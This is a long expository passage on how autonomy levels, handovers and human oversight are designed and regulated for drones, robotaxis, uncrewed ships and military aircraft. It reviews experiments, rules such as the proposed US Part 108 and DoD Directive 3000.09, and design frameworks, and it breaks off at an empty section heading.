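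Automating a task helps most if it relieves the kind of attention that is in short supply. In an experiment with a simulated ground robot, 60 students drove along a route, spotted armed people on video and noted changes on a map. Most of this work was visual. One group had a sound alert for map changes, and the other had automatic driving. When each group's aid stayed on throughout, the group with the sound alert correctly identified 60% of the map changes, compared with 43% for the group with automatic driving. Driving was only a small part of the load, so automating it freed little visual attention.

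The students also tried an adaptive version, in which the aid switched on and off with the difficulty of the map task. They identified fewer map changes, 50% with the sound and 41% with automatic driving, but across both groups they spotted more armed people, 75% compared with 71%. Heart measurements suggested that adaptive sound lowered workload, while adaptive driving raised it.

The experiment compares constant with intermittent help, so it does not show how much well-timed help would achieve. Difficulty changed every six minutes and the aid switched on or off three minutes later, so the aid was on for half of the difficult time and half of the easy time. A timer that ignored difficulty could have produced the same schedule. The experiment also covered only routine work, and neither aid failed unexpectedly.

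Even when automation takes over the right task, the operator may do better by keeping part of it. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, asked 12 pilots to follow a flight path, watch lights and gauges, and destroy ground targets in a simulator. The computer could take over the whole targeting task, or find the target and choose the weapon but leave the pilot to fire. Pilots followed the path most accurately when the computer did everything. But they responded faster to the lights and gauges when they kept the decision to fire, averaging 3.28 seconds instead of 3.81.

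In Hancock's experiment, the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target of each automated trial. When the computer also fired the weapon, the pilots missed only one of these errors. But they had good reason to be alert, because Hancock had told them in advance that they would have to report how many targets the computer destroyed correctly. The trials also lasted only six minutes. Noticing a first failure after months of reliable service would be much harder.

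The level of autonomy stayed fixed within each trial. Hancock is sceptical about moving a task repeatedly between person and computer, because performance suffers each time people give up or resume manual control. One alternative is to divide the task permanently, for example by automating altitude while the pilot steers left and right. Switching doesn't always harm performance, however. In an early test on a desktop flight simulation, 24 non-pilots benefited from short spells of automation and showed no loss of performance when they returned to manual control.

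Longer periods of automation may free more attention for other work. Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, gave people a control task to do while they also monitored a gauge. Automation at a low, intermediate or high level ran the control task for 20, 40 or 60% of the time, and people did it by hand for the rest. Kaber and Endsley also compared these arrangements with fully manual and fully automated control. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, apparently an earlier account of the same experiment, reports 30 participants.

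The level of automation mattered most for awareness and for performance on the main task. People performed best with low-level automation. Intermediate levels improved awareness but not performance or workload. The share of time under automation mattered most for how hard the main task felt and how well people watched the gauge, and both improved as the share rose. Combining the best level with the best timing did not produce the best result, so a designer can't choose each separately and expect the benefits to add up.

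Control changed on a schedule, regardless of the person's state, so the experiment tested the timing of automation but not software that detects overload. The reported results also concern routine work, so they don't show whether regular periods of manual control prepare people for an unexpected failure.

### Who should make the change?

Vogl and colleagues compared two ways of changing the level of autonomy in their four-job task. With forced handoffs, the software took over jobs and handed them back automatically, and the aviators could not overrule it. With voluntary handoffs, a coloured switch showed what the software recommended, and the aviators decided whether to follow it.

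During each ten-minute session, the researchers froze the simulation and asked participants questions about it. Voluntary handoffs raised scores for understanding (out of 1) from 0.70 to 0.85 with a plain display and from 0.57 to 0.82 with a fuller one. This was one of the clearest effects in the experiment, but one question was about which jobs the software had recently automated, and people who had pressed the switches themselves would find that easier to remember.

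Aviators also spent less time watching the automated fuel task when they had chosen to hand it over. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as greater trust. Watching it less isn't necessarily an improvement, because the automation performed at only about 80% and its work still needed checking.

These results favour asking the operator before changing the level, at least when there is time. They don't show how people would respond to an automatic change they could reverse, since the forced version had no override. The automation's imperfection was also known and constant, so the experiment did not test whether the operators' better understanding would help them recover from a surprise failure.

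Other evidence suggests that people benefit from choosing the level of autonomy themselves. Johnson summarises experiments by Jürgen Sauer and colleagues in which people under high stress were more confident and worked more actively when they controlled the level. When the system changed the level in response to performance, fatigue and anxiety sometimes increased, perhaps because people felt that the system was correcting them. But Sauer and colleagues found no clear difference in performance on the main task under low stress, so the benefit may depend on how demanding the work is.

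### Calling a play

Choosing a level sets how independently the vehicle works, but not what it does. Delegation by *plays* sets both. The human factors researchers Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman developed the idea from team sports, in which a coach calls a named plan that the players already know. For the pipeline drone, a play called "inspect patch" might mean leaving the route, descending to ten metres, photographing the ground from three sides and rejoining the route.

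A busy operator can call the play by name and let the software work out the details. An operator with more time can set the height, keep the drone away from a road or draw the whole path. Each extra instruction takes time but makes a surprise less likely. Suppose naming the play takes five seconds and each setting takes another five, so an interaction with five settings lasts 30 seconds. If the drones run unattended for 120 seconds at a time and never have to wait, the fan-out is 120/30 + 1 = 5 with all the settings, and 120/5 + 1 = 25 with the name alone. Nobody could keep track of 25 drones this way, but the figure shows how much time the details take.

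Plays are a form of adaptable automation, since the operator decides how much to delegate. They work only in situations that somebody planned for, and the operator has to know what each play requires. The technician at Nogales who cut the link in effect called a play that was impossible without an engine. Software that checked the requirements first could have reported that the play would fail.

### Either side may take a task

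In mixed-initiative control, either the person or the computer may take over a task or offer to do so. Johnson gives the example of a system that detects a problem and asks whether it should step in. In a stronger version, the system acts without asking first. For example, if the pipeline drone's laser scanner detects a wire while the operator is flying by hand towards the dark patch, the drone takes over, climbs clear and offers to return control. The operator can still override it.

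This arrangement needs a rule for when the operator and the drone act at the same time. If the operator is pushing the stick forward as the drone starts to climb, they may be overriding it deliberately or responding to a picture from before the climb. With a delay of 300 milliseconds, the drone's software cannot distinguish between the two. A separate override button makes the operator's intention clear.

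The designer also has to make sure that either the drone or the operator is always in control. If the drone returns control as soon as it has cleared the wire, but the operator is still waiting for it to finish, nobody is flying it. The drone should therefore keep control until the operator accepts it, and hover or land if the operator doesn't respond. An aircraft that can't hover needs a different safe fallback.

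Johnson recommends mixed initiative with a quick override. This is sensible, but the pooled results support it only weakly because they combine adaptive and adaptable systems and include no separate figure for mixed initiative.

### What the operator needs to see

At a handover, the interface has to show the vehicle's state, its planned actions, its uncertainty and the time left to act. Suppose the pipeline drone loses satellite positioning while hovering 12 metres from a pylon. Its position estimate is accurate to within 2 metres, but the possible error grows by half a metre every second.

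- **State:** the drone is hovering, the software has control, and the battery is at 35%.
- **Intention:** it will land in the field below unless the operator takes over.
- **Uncertainty:** its position could be wrong by 2 metres, and the error is growing.
- **Time left:** after (12 − 2) ÷ 0.5 = 20 seconds, the drone can no longer be sure of missing the pylon.

If the operator needs eight seconds to take in the scene and the link adds a third of a second, fewer than 12 seconds remain for a decision and a manoeuvre. A bare "GPS lost" warning would leave the operator to work all this out. The Watchkeeper's "land status timeout" message had a similar fault.

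More information can also distract. In half of the sessions, Vogl and colleagues gave the aviators an extra panel that showed their estimated workload and the thresholds at which the software would act, and let them make some adjustments to its decisions. The researchers conclude that the panel increased workload and reduced awareness, though most of their averages show the opposite, and they recommend hiding such information during demanding flight.

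| Measure | Panel hidden | Panel shown |
|---|---|---|
| Handling several jobs at once (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Responding to warning lights (out of 100) | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Understanding the situation (out of 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Predicting what comes next (out of 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Workload reported by the aviators (out of 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |

These figures average the forced and voluntary sessions. Only understanding was better with the panel hidden. Vogl and colleagues reversed the first two scores before the analysis so that higher numbers meant more workload. A mix-up over the signs may explain part of the conflict, but it would not explain the result for prediction, which they did not reverse. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is a poor reason to hide information from operators. The panel explained why the software changed the level, not what a vehicle was about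 to do, so the experiment did not test the four items above.

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem of how to move between supervising a fleet and flying one of its drones. The pilot wears a headset that displays a three-dimensional model of the site, with miniature drones inspecting the buildings. Each drone can work by itself, follow waypoints the pilot places on the model, or fly under manual control. When the pilot takes over a drone, a yellow marker identifies it on the model and on a flat map, and its status changes to "Manual". The pilot can fly only one drone at a time. The others continue automatically and, if they run into serious trouble, hold their position or return home.

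In an early version, the view automatically turned, zoomed in and followed whichever drone the pilot selected. Pilots could take control more quickly, but they lost track of the rest of the mission. The final version centres and zooms more gently.

Six experienced pilots used the interface for seven-minute simulated inspections with 5, 10 and 15 drones. Their awareness of the drones' condition fell from 0.86 out of 1 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen, and their workload rose. The larger fleets still covered more of the 532 inspection points, with totals of about 198, 382 and 482 (average coverage per drone multiplied by the number of drones). With 15 drones, some pilots largely gave up manual flying and rerouting, and stepped in only when an alert required it. Being able to change the level of autonomy is therefore less useful when the operator is too busy to do so.

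The missions included losses of satellite positioning, but the pilots had practised with the system and were alerted to each problem, so the experiment didn't test automation that fails without warning. It also didn't compare the interface with another, so it can't show whether this design made handovers faster or safer than an ordinary screen would.

### Is the flexibility worth the complexity?

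Johnson's meta-analysis gives the broadest estimate of the benefit. It measures each effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's results vary.

| Outcome | Average improvement | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

If results follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.35 means the average person with adaptive automation does better than about 64% of people without it. That would be a useful gain, but the comparison group mixes people who worked manually with people who used fixed automation, so some of the benefit may come from having any automation at all. Johnson also doesn't list the 35 studies or report how much their results varied, so other researchers can't easily check the averages.

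The safety figure is less reassuring than it looks because it combines responses to critical events and recovery from failures with measures of awareness. Some of the studies examined how people coped when automation failed, but the average doesn't show how much of the improvement came from those studies. The meta-analysis that Wickens and colleagues worked on linked higher fixed levels of automation to worse recovery. Johnson argues that changing the level at the right moments can reduce this harm. This is plausible, but the other experiments described here don't test it. Only Hancock's included a specific automation error, and its levels were fixed.

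There is even less evidence on manual skill. Regular periods of manual work should keep operators in practice, but none of Johnson's 35 studies measured skill over the long term. Only two tested people on the manual task afterwards. One found no significant difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation.

These gains are uncertain, and every additional mode creates more changes to test and practise. A drone with three modes has 3 × 2 = 6 possible changes from one mode to another, and a crew could practise all six in a simulator, including some in which the automation fails just as it hands over control. The pipeline drone's four switchable functions can be combined in 16 ways, which allows 16 × 15 = 240 possible changes. No crew could rehearse all 240, and many would occur so rarely that an operator might first meet one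 in an emergency.

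## Where do vehicles in service and their rules place the human?

Few vehicles in service offer their operators that many modes. To get permission to run one, a company usually has to settle who steers, who decides in an unusual situation, and what the vehicle does if the operator doesn't respond. The table shows typical arrangements.

| Vehicle | Who steers | Who decides in an unusual situation | If the operator doesn't respond |
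|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely driven car | A distant driver | The distant driver | The car stops itself |
| Robotaxi | The car | The car, sometimes with a distant person's advice or approval | The car waits or stops |
| Drone under the proposed US rule | The drone | The drone, unless a coordinator steps in | The drone flies on, or follows a set procedure if the link has failed |
| Uncrewed ship | A computer or someone ashore | A master, who may be ashore | The ship follows a fallback planned in advance |
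| Military drone escorting a fighter | The drone | The fighter pilot, who chooses the plan | The drone follows its current plan or a fallback, and the rules on weapons apply separately |

### Remote driving and remote assistance

Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, distinguish kinds of remote help by where the information enters the car's software. Suppose a delivery van blocks the only lane on a street with a solid centre line, and an empty car stops behind it. A distant person could tell the car that the van is parked and not waiting in traffic, which enters at the "sense" stage, or choose a path around it, which enters at the "plan" stage. Both are remote assistance, because the car still does the driving. A command sent directly to the steering or brakes enters at the "act" stage and is remote driving.

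A remote operator's equipment doesn't determine whether they are driving the car or assisting it. Shi and colleagues give the example of a car that stops for a shadow it has mistaken for an obstacle. A remote assistant with a steering wheel and pedals could show that the road is clear by driving straight on. If the car uses this input only to reclassify the shadow and then plans its own movement, the person has assisted the car but not driven it.

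Delay matters much less to an assistant than to a remote driver, because an assistant can study the scene for several seconds before answering, provided the car is stopped somewhere safe.

Germany has separate rules for remote driving and remote assistance. It has allowed remote driving on public roads since December 2025, under a five-year ordinance whose title describes it as a set of exceptions to ordinary traffic rules, so remote driving is still experimental there. Operators need approval for a particular area, and the car must be able to stop safely by itself if the connection fails. The person steering remotely counts as the driver. This is close to how Vay's drivers work in Las Vegas.

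### One request for assistance

In 2021, Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to cover self-driving cars at SAE level 4. The amended act calls the remote assistant a "technical supervisor". Shi and colleagues describe how the work is divided, and the blocked street is an example of how a request would go.

1. The car works out that it can pass the van only by crossing the solid line. Since this would break a traffic rule, it puts itself in a minimal risk condition, for example by standing still with its hazard lights on.
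2. It alerts the technical supervisor and sends the information needed to judge the situation.
3. It offers a manoeuvre, such as crossing the line at walking pace. The supervisor can release this manoeuvre or suggest another.
4. The car checks the manoeuvre before carrying it out. If a cyclist is coming the other way, it can refuse.
5. If the check finds no danger, the car steers around the van by itself.

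This is management by consent, except that the car also has a veto. If the supervisor never answers, the car stays where it is. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car between requests, but has to find out what caused each minimal risk manoeuvre, and whether it was necessary, before the car leaves the resulting state.

The car's own check guards well against a careless answer, but it depends on the car correctly detecting what is on the road, and the car often requests help because it can't. If an assistant says that an apparent obstacle is harmless, the car may ignore an object it would otherwise have avoided. Shi and colleagues consider continuous monitoring mandatory whenever an answer takes the car outside its operational design domain in this way, because the car can no longer reliably avoid collisions. After a single answer, an assistant may therefore have to act as a supervisor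 and watch the car closely until it is back inside that domain.

A remote assistant can make a car less safe by answering even a simple question wrongly. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin sent a remote assistant a query about whether a school bus ahead had its warning signals on. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the assistant wrongly answered no, and the car, which had correctly stopped, drove past the bus.

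### How many people stand behind a robotaxi?

Robotaxi companies publish few staffing figures, and those they publish cover different groups of staff. In 2023 the New York Times reported that Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers per car, who stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Cruise replied that it had roughly one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars and that its cars received help 2–4% of the time. Both staffing figures could be right, because the newspaper counted all the staff who supported the fleet, while Cruise counted only remote assistants.

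Cruise's figures imply that each assistant was busy between 30% (15 × 2%) and 80% (20 × 4%) of the time. The upper end exceeds the 70% limit that researchers recommend. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for around 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If all the cars were on the road and every assistant worked constantly, helping one car at a time, the average car could receive help for 2.3% of the time (70 ÷ 3,000). Any idle time for the assistants would lower that share, while parked cars would raise it for those on the road. Waymo didn't say how often its cars request help, so outsiders can't work out how much capacity it has for a rush of requests like the one during San Francisco's power cut.

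A low ratio of staff to cars suggests capable software, but it could also mean that cars wait longer for an answer. To tell the difference, regulators would need the number of requests, the time each takes and the longest waits.

### The proposed US drone rule

Most commercial drone pilots in the United States fly under Part 107. Badgi explains that the pilot or a chain of observers must keep the drone in sight unless the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants a waiver. The GAO, the US Congress's auditor, notes that applicants for permission to fly out of sight must show how they will detect and avoid other aircraft. The training company Pilot Institute describes a pipeline operator who needs 20 waivers to keep inspections running.

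Part 108 would replace this system for flights beyond the pilot's sight, but it is not yet final. The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and had 16 months by law to finish the rule. Ryan reports that the White House office that reviews federal regulations has had the final version since 10 July 2026. The description below is of the proposal, and the final text may differ.

The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* lists two main jobs. An operations supervisor is responsible for the safety of the whole operation. A flight coordinator oversees the flights and intervenes "to ensure safe conditions, if necessary". Neither needs a pilot certificate. The FAA's reason, quoted by the drone news site DroneXL (2025), is that the industry increasingly relies on technology instead of human intervention to keep flights safe.

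Most of the pipeline company's inspections would probably need an aerial survey permit, which allows up to 25 drones of up to 110 pounds each. According to Pilot Institute, a drone could fly within 50 feet of a pipeline without further FAA authorisation if the owner agreed. The drone would have to keep itself stable in normal and abnormal conditions. The coordinator would need five hours' supervised experience with that model, and another five every 12 months.

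The pipeline drone's coordinator might have a simplified interface with commands to pause, return or land, but no sticks for steering around a pylon. If the coordinator did nothing, the drone would continue its route and automatically avoid other aircraft that broadcast their position. If the link failed, the drone would follow the procedure the company had prepared to get its flying area approved.

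The permit's limit of 25 drones applies to the company, so one coordinator could not necessarily look after all of them. The manufacturer would have to estimate and state each model's fan-out, the number of drones one coordinator can handle, and the FAA would assess plans to fly several at once case by case. An estimate from flights along an empty desert pipeline could be far too high for the same model near a town.

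### Would a manual backstop help?

The most disputed part of the proposal is its treatment of pilots. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) summarizes more than 3,000 public comments. Industry groups object that the simplified interface would remove human intervention as a safety backstop and stop operations that rely on skilled pilots. The delivery company DroneUp also opposes dropping the remote pilot, arguing that vague new titles such as "flight coordinator" weaken the clear accountability that aviation safety depends on.

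The backstop argument is weak for a coordinator who looks after several drones and has flown this model for five hours. Experiments on returning to manual control suggest that such a person would often be slow to understand the problem and out of practice at solving it. If the company's drones can't handle a failure unless that person takes manual control, they are not ready for this kind of service.

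The case for manual control is much stronger for a crew that flies by hand every day. A pilot who inspects damaged bridges may need to move the camera around a hanging cable that no planner knew about, and has the practice to do it. The FAA's proposal would end new Part 107 waivers for flights beyond the pilot's sight, so this pilot could lose the current way to get permission and have no other.

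A counter-proposal on DroneXL (2025) would leave most of Part 108 in place but add a path for low-risk flights under a certificated remote pilot, who could steer with an ordinary controller or use a simple pre-programmed route. This answers the bridge pilot's objection better than giving every coordinator manual controls would, but the FAA would have to define low risk and maintain a second set of requirements.

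At present, drones have to give way to all crewed aircraft. Under the proposed Part 108, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would have to give way to the drone in some places, though not around airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. Pilots' groups told the FAA that this creates a "one-way visibility gap", since the drones could not use the standard broadcasting system. The pilot of a crop-spraying aircraft would have to spot a small drone by eye and turn away from it. In this case, the rule would move the job of avoiding a collision from the remote pilot to someone who may be even worse placed to do it.

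### The European approach

European drone rules are based on the risk of a flight and leave more freedom over who or what controls the drone. In the "open" category, which covers low-risk flights within sight, the pilot must be able to keep control of the drone except when the link fails. Most flights beyond sight fall into the "specific" category, where the operator usually needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment.

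The standard method first estimates the risk to people on the ground from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. It then estimates the chance of meeting another aircraft. The two estimates determine which of six assurance levels applies. A higher level requires stronger evidence that the crew, the link and the drone are reliable. The pipeline company could propose a drone that a pilot steers by hand or one that flies its own route, and it would have to show that its choice was safe enough for the area.

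If no remote pilot can intervene in the flight, the operator has to assign the pilot's responsibilities to somebody or something else. For example, a detection system might check for nearby helicopters, and a supervisor might decide whether to cancel a flight in bad weather.

Europe also has ready-made scenarios for common flights, which need only a declaration from the operator. One allows a drone to fly up to a kilometre from its pilot over a controlled area with few people nearby. If no observers are watching the airspace, the drone has to follow a pre-programmed route once it is out of the pilot's sight. A computer then steers, while the pilot, who can see only a screen, remains responsible and can intervene.

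The European method suits unusual operations because it doesn't require one type of interface. But it takes time, because each operator must build a case and an authority must judge it. Part 108 is meant to reduce that work with standard permits, although it would still require approval for every flying area. According to DLA Piper, an association of drone companies complained that this amounts to "another waiver system".

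### Ships and the master ashore

A ship's master has legal duties that are hard to transfer to a computer. International collision rules require every vessel to keep a proper look-out by sight and hearing. The master must also help people in distress at sea if they can do so without serious danger to the ship. Cameras and microphones may be able to keep the look-out, but a ship with nobody on board can't easily pull someone out of the water. It might still report the person's position, stay nearby or release a life raft.

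The International Maritime Organization has been writing the MASS Code for autonomous ships to cover such gaps. The code sets goals and lets designers choose how to meet them. Under a timetable from June 2025, member states were due to adopt a voluntary version for cargo ships in May 2026. They are due to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030, which would take effect in January 2032. Until then, a ship's flag state and the countries whose waters it enters largely decide what it may do.

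In 2023 a joint group from three of the organisation's committees agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, whatever its level of automation. Under the agreement, the master need not be on board but must have the means to intervene when necessary. Different people may serve as master during one voyage, as long as only one is responsible at any time.

These principles allow a computer to steer and to choose a course around other ships, but a person must be answerable for any ship an owner sends out. The duty to provide a means of intervention is harder to interpret, because a master ashore can't intervene while the satellite link is down. To be safe during an outage, a ship needs an automatic fallback, such as slowing down, holding position or heading for open water.

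In *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* (Haagensen, 2026), an executive of the marine survey company Ocean Infinity describes a coastal surveillance job in the Middle East where a small team in a control centre ashore oversees several uncrewed vessels and intervenes when needed. The company's larger survey ships still carry a small crew, while people ashore operate some of the equipment and watch for marine mammals.

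Haagensen argues that uncrewed work is harder to organise because nobody is aboard to fix a fault. An engineer on a crewed ship can clear weed from a cooling-water intake in a few minutes, but an uncrewed vessel may need a second intake and a way to switch to it from shore. The article gives no failure rates or numbers of vessels per operator, and Haagensen's company sells these services, so it is better evidence of how the work is arranged than of how safe it is.

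Ships give a distant operator more time than cars or aircraft. Two ships six nautical miles apart, approaching head-on at 12 knots each, will meet in 15 minutes, so an operator who needs two minutes to understand the situation still has time to act. The margin is much smaller in a crowded harbour, where one operator could not safely divide attention among several ships.

### Flying beside a fighter

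The US Air Force wants its fighter pilots to direct uncrewed jets called Collaborative Combat Aircraft. These would fly with crewed fighters, carry sensors or missiles, and take on the most dangerous parts of a mission. Two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025.

A fighter pilot can't steer a second aircraft by hand while flying the first, so these designs depend on supervisory control. The pilot, or an operator on the ground, assigns a task such as searching an area or holding a position in formation, and software on the uncrewed jet works out the flight path and moves the controls. Anduril said nobody flew its prototype with a stick and throttle, even on the first flight.

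The pilot also has to know what several such aircraft are about to do. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) presents a cockpit display that the German Aerospace Center developed with fighter pilots. A planning computer assigns tasks to the drones and suggests new plans when something changes. The pilot supervises the current plan, chooses between alternatives and can alter them.

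In their example, eight drones are flying to attack an airfield when a missile battery appears near the runway. The display shows that the current plan now has an expected success rate of 40%, 60% compliance with the mission's objectives and a risk of 80%. Coloured icons below these figures show the causes, which are the danger to the drones and the targets they can no longer reach. Two new plans appear beside the current one, and the map shows which drone would attack which target under each. If there is time, the pilot can open further details, such as a timeline.

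Three numbers are quick to compare, but the top one, the success rate, could mislead. Ernst and colleagues call it the sum of the other two measures, but the figures in the example fit an average of compliance (60%) and safety (100% − 80% risk = 20%). If the display worked this way, a plan that sent every drone home would have no compliance and no risk, and would score 50%, higher than the current plan's 40%, despite achieving nothing. A pilot in a hurry might need to see objectives and risk separately, without a combined score.

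The display is a design concept that the researchers have not yet evaluated with fighter pilots. In earlier simulations of a similar display for airline and drone pilots, participants recognised abnormal states accurately. Choosing between two attack plans is a different task, especially for someone who is also flying a fighter under threat. The paper doesn't specify what the drones should do if the pilot is too busy to choose. They could fly into the missile battery if they kept to the old plan, and switching automatically to the plan the computer recommends would replace management by consent with management by exception.

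### Deciding to use a weapon

A drone's flight can be automated separately from the decision to attack. If a pilot selects one enemy radar as a target, and an uncrewed jet finds its own way there and releases a missile, a person has chosen the target even though the flight is almost wholly automatic. Software chooses the target if an operator steers a drone by hand over the same area and its missile launches by itself at any radar that switches on.

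US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 regulates the second kind of decision. Its 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The uncrewed jet with the chosen radar would be semi-autonomous under these definitions, and the hand-flown drone would carry an autonomous weapon.

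The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could exercise that judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to activate the weapon, so a person need not approve every shot. The directive does not set one level for all weapons, because the right level depends on the system and its use.

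Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Those officials check, among other things, that the weapon has passed realistic tests and that it will stop or ask for instructions if it can't complete its task within the time and area the commander set. The directive exempts some systems from this review, including supervised defences that protect bases and crewed ships against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in urgent cases.

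The rule for losing contact with the operator is stricter for semi-autonomous weapons than for autonomous ones. Without contact, a semi-autonomous weapon may not choose a new target, but it may still attack one the pilot had already selected, such as a radar. As the flight continues, the pilot's decision may become outdated, for example if an ambulance parks next to the radar.

Supporters of wider autonomy argue mainly that human approval can come too late or be blocked. A missile that travels at one kilometre a second and appears ten kilometres away leaves ten seconds for a response, and a ship's crew could be killed while waiting for approval. Enemy jamming can also stop approval from arriving, which makes a drone that always needs it useless just when its side needs it most. Supporters add that software doesn't panic or get tired.

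Opponents reply that a machine can't be held responsible for a death, and that sensors may not provide the understanding of a situation needed to tell whether a person is a fighter, a civilian or somebody trying to surrender. A software error could also occur in every aircraft that runs the same software before anybody notices. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the rest.

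Speed is a strong reason to automate defence against missiles, which are easy to tell from people and arrive too fast for discussion. It is a poor reason to let a drone choose what to attack on the ground, since a pilot can often select a fixed target before the link fails. Jamming is a better reason to let the drone choose, but only for targets that move or appear after contact is lost, when the risk of a wrong choice is also greatest.

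Requiring a human decision doesn't guarantee good judgement. In March 2003 a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. They decided to fire with little means of judging whether the software was right. Full autonomy would not have saved the Tornado, because the software had already misclassified it, but more time or an independent way to identify the aircraft might have.

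## How can a designer choose the level for a given vehicle and mission?

Rules narrow the choice of autonomy level but rarely determine it. Researchers have proposed several ways to choose, and they disagree about whether a level is the right thing to choose.

### Test the operator, then the cost of errors

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens meant their four-stage model to guide this decision. The designer picks a provisional level for each stage, from acquiring information to acting on it, then tests how it affects the operator's workload and situation awareness, and whether it leads to loss of skill or complacency, which means checking the automation too little because it usually works. If the results are poor, the designer changes the level and tests again. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is, how serious the consequences of its mistakes would be and how easily it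 fits in with other systems. If there is a problem with any of these, the designer goes back to the start.

Suppose the pipeline team first lets the software decide whether a dark patch is oil and fly the detour unless the operator objects. In a simulator, operators find the work easy but let most of the wrong detours through. The team could instead require operators to approve each detour, or give them more time to veto it. A wrong detour over a field wastes battery, but one beside a motorway could hurt somebody, so the team might keep the veto over fields and require approval near roads.

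The procedure is hard to follow in practice. Complacency depends on how reliable the software is, so the designer needs a reliability figure before testing operators. Skill fades over months, so most simulator tests, which last hours, are too short to measure the loss. The procedure also doesn't specify how to weigh the criteria against each other. If a higher level cuts workload by a fifth but makes recovery three seconds slower, the designer still has to decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

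### Divide the work across the mission

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) rejects the use of levels. The board reviewed many military studies of levels and found them "not particularly helpful" to designers. It objected that levels draw attention to the computer alone rather than to the computer and operator together, and that they wrongly suggest a vehicle stays at one level for a whole mission.

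The board wanted designers to assign each mental task to a person or a computer, and to examine the result from three angles, including who benefits and the phase of the mission. The beneficiary may be the vehicle's operator, the leader of a team with several vehicles, or the commander of the whole mission. The phase matters because planning, routine flight and landing offer different opportunities to automate. The board found that developers had concentrated on the vehicle and on routine flight. For the pipeline company, software that plans next week's flights or sorts the pictures after landing might save more work than a better autopilot.

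The last angle is a set of five trade-offs, which the table applies to the pipeline.

| Trade-off | How the pipeline inspection could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Best results in expected conditions, or ability to cope with surprises | A route planned for maximum distance leaves no battery for a detour |
| Following a plan efficiently, or checking that it still makes sense | The drone keeps to its route after the wind has changed |
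| Central decisions, or decisions spread among vehicles and people | Every small change has to wait for one fleet planner |
| A close view, or a wide one | Sharp pictures of the pipe hide an approaching storm |
| Short-term goals, or long-term ones | Finishing today's inspection wears out a motor needed tomorrow |

Improving one part of a system can create work in another, as happened with the Predator. According to the board, the extra data it collected required 30% more analysts, but only 5% of the data reached soldiers on foot. The board also estimated that automatic take-off and landing could cut the Predator's operating costs by 30%.

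The framework is a good checklist, but it doesn't weight the trade-offs. It also brings levels back in another form, because a designer who gives a task to the computer must still decide whether the operator approves each action, can veto it, or only hears about it later.

Some evidence suggests that levels help when designers apply them to one function at a time. In a chapter of Williams and Scharre's NATO book *Autonomous Systems* (2015), Erik Theunissen and Brandon Suarez describe a US standards committee working on how drones should detect and avoid other aircraft. Its members had been stuck on whether software must do the avoiding, but made progress by splitting the job into functions and listing suitable levels for each. Theunissen and Suarez give radar detection as a function that may need automation, because a pilot can't pick out aircraft from the raw signal. A committee paper concluded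 that a pilot with enough time didn't need software to recommend one specific manoeuvre.

### The link sets a minimum and proof sets a maximum

According to Theunissen and Suarez, the minimum level of autonomy depends on the capacity and delay of the link to the operator, the visual cues it leaves out, and the functions that must continue when it fails. The maximum depends largely on what the manufacturer can prove about the software, because complex software is difficult to certify to very high reliability. More autonomy may also shift legal liability from the operator to the manufacturer.

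Automatic landing illustrates the burden of proof. The target is no more than one catastrophic accident in a billion landings. Suppose a pilot decides by a height of 100 feet whether to continue, depending on whether the runway is in view. In the risk analysis, this decision cuts the risk tenfold, so the automation alone can have up to one accident in 100 million landings. Without the pilot's decision, the automation has to meet the one-in-a-billion target by itself. But if pilots actually prevented only half of these accidents, the risk would be five times the target.

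The time left before a collision can also determine whether the pilot or the software should act. If software misjudges another aircraft's sideways speed by 2 metres per second, its prediction is wrong by 40 metres after 20 seconds and 240 metres after two minutes, so early warnings include many false alarms. Theunissen and Suarez therefore describe two safety nets. Well before a possible collision, software shows the pilot which manoeuvres would be safe, and the pilot can choose one or wait for better information. In the last minute or less, the aircraft avoids the collision automatically, because the pilot has missed the danger, reacted too slowly or lost the link.

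Some crewed aircraft already use this arrangement. By February 2015, more than 440 US F-16 fighters had a system that takes over if the pilot is about to fly into the ground. The first officially reported rescue on a mission had come three months earlier.

### A simple expected-value model

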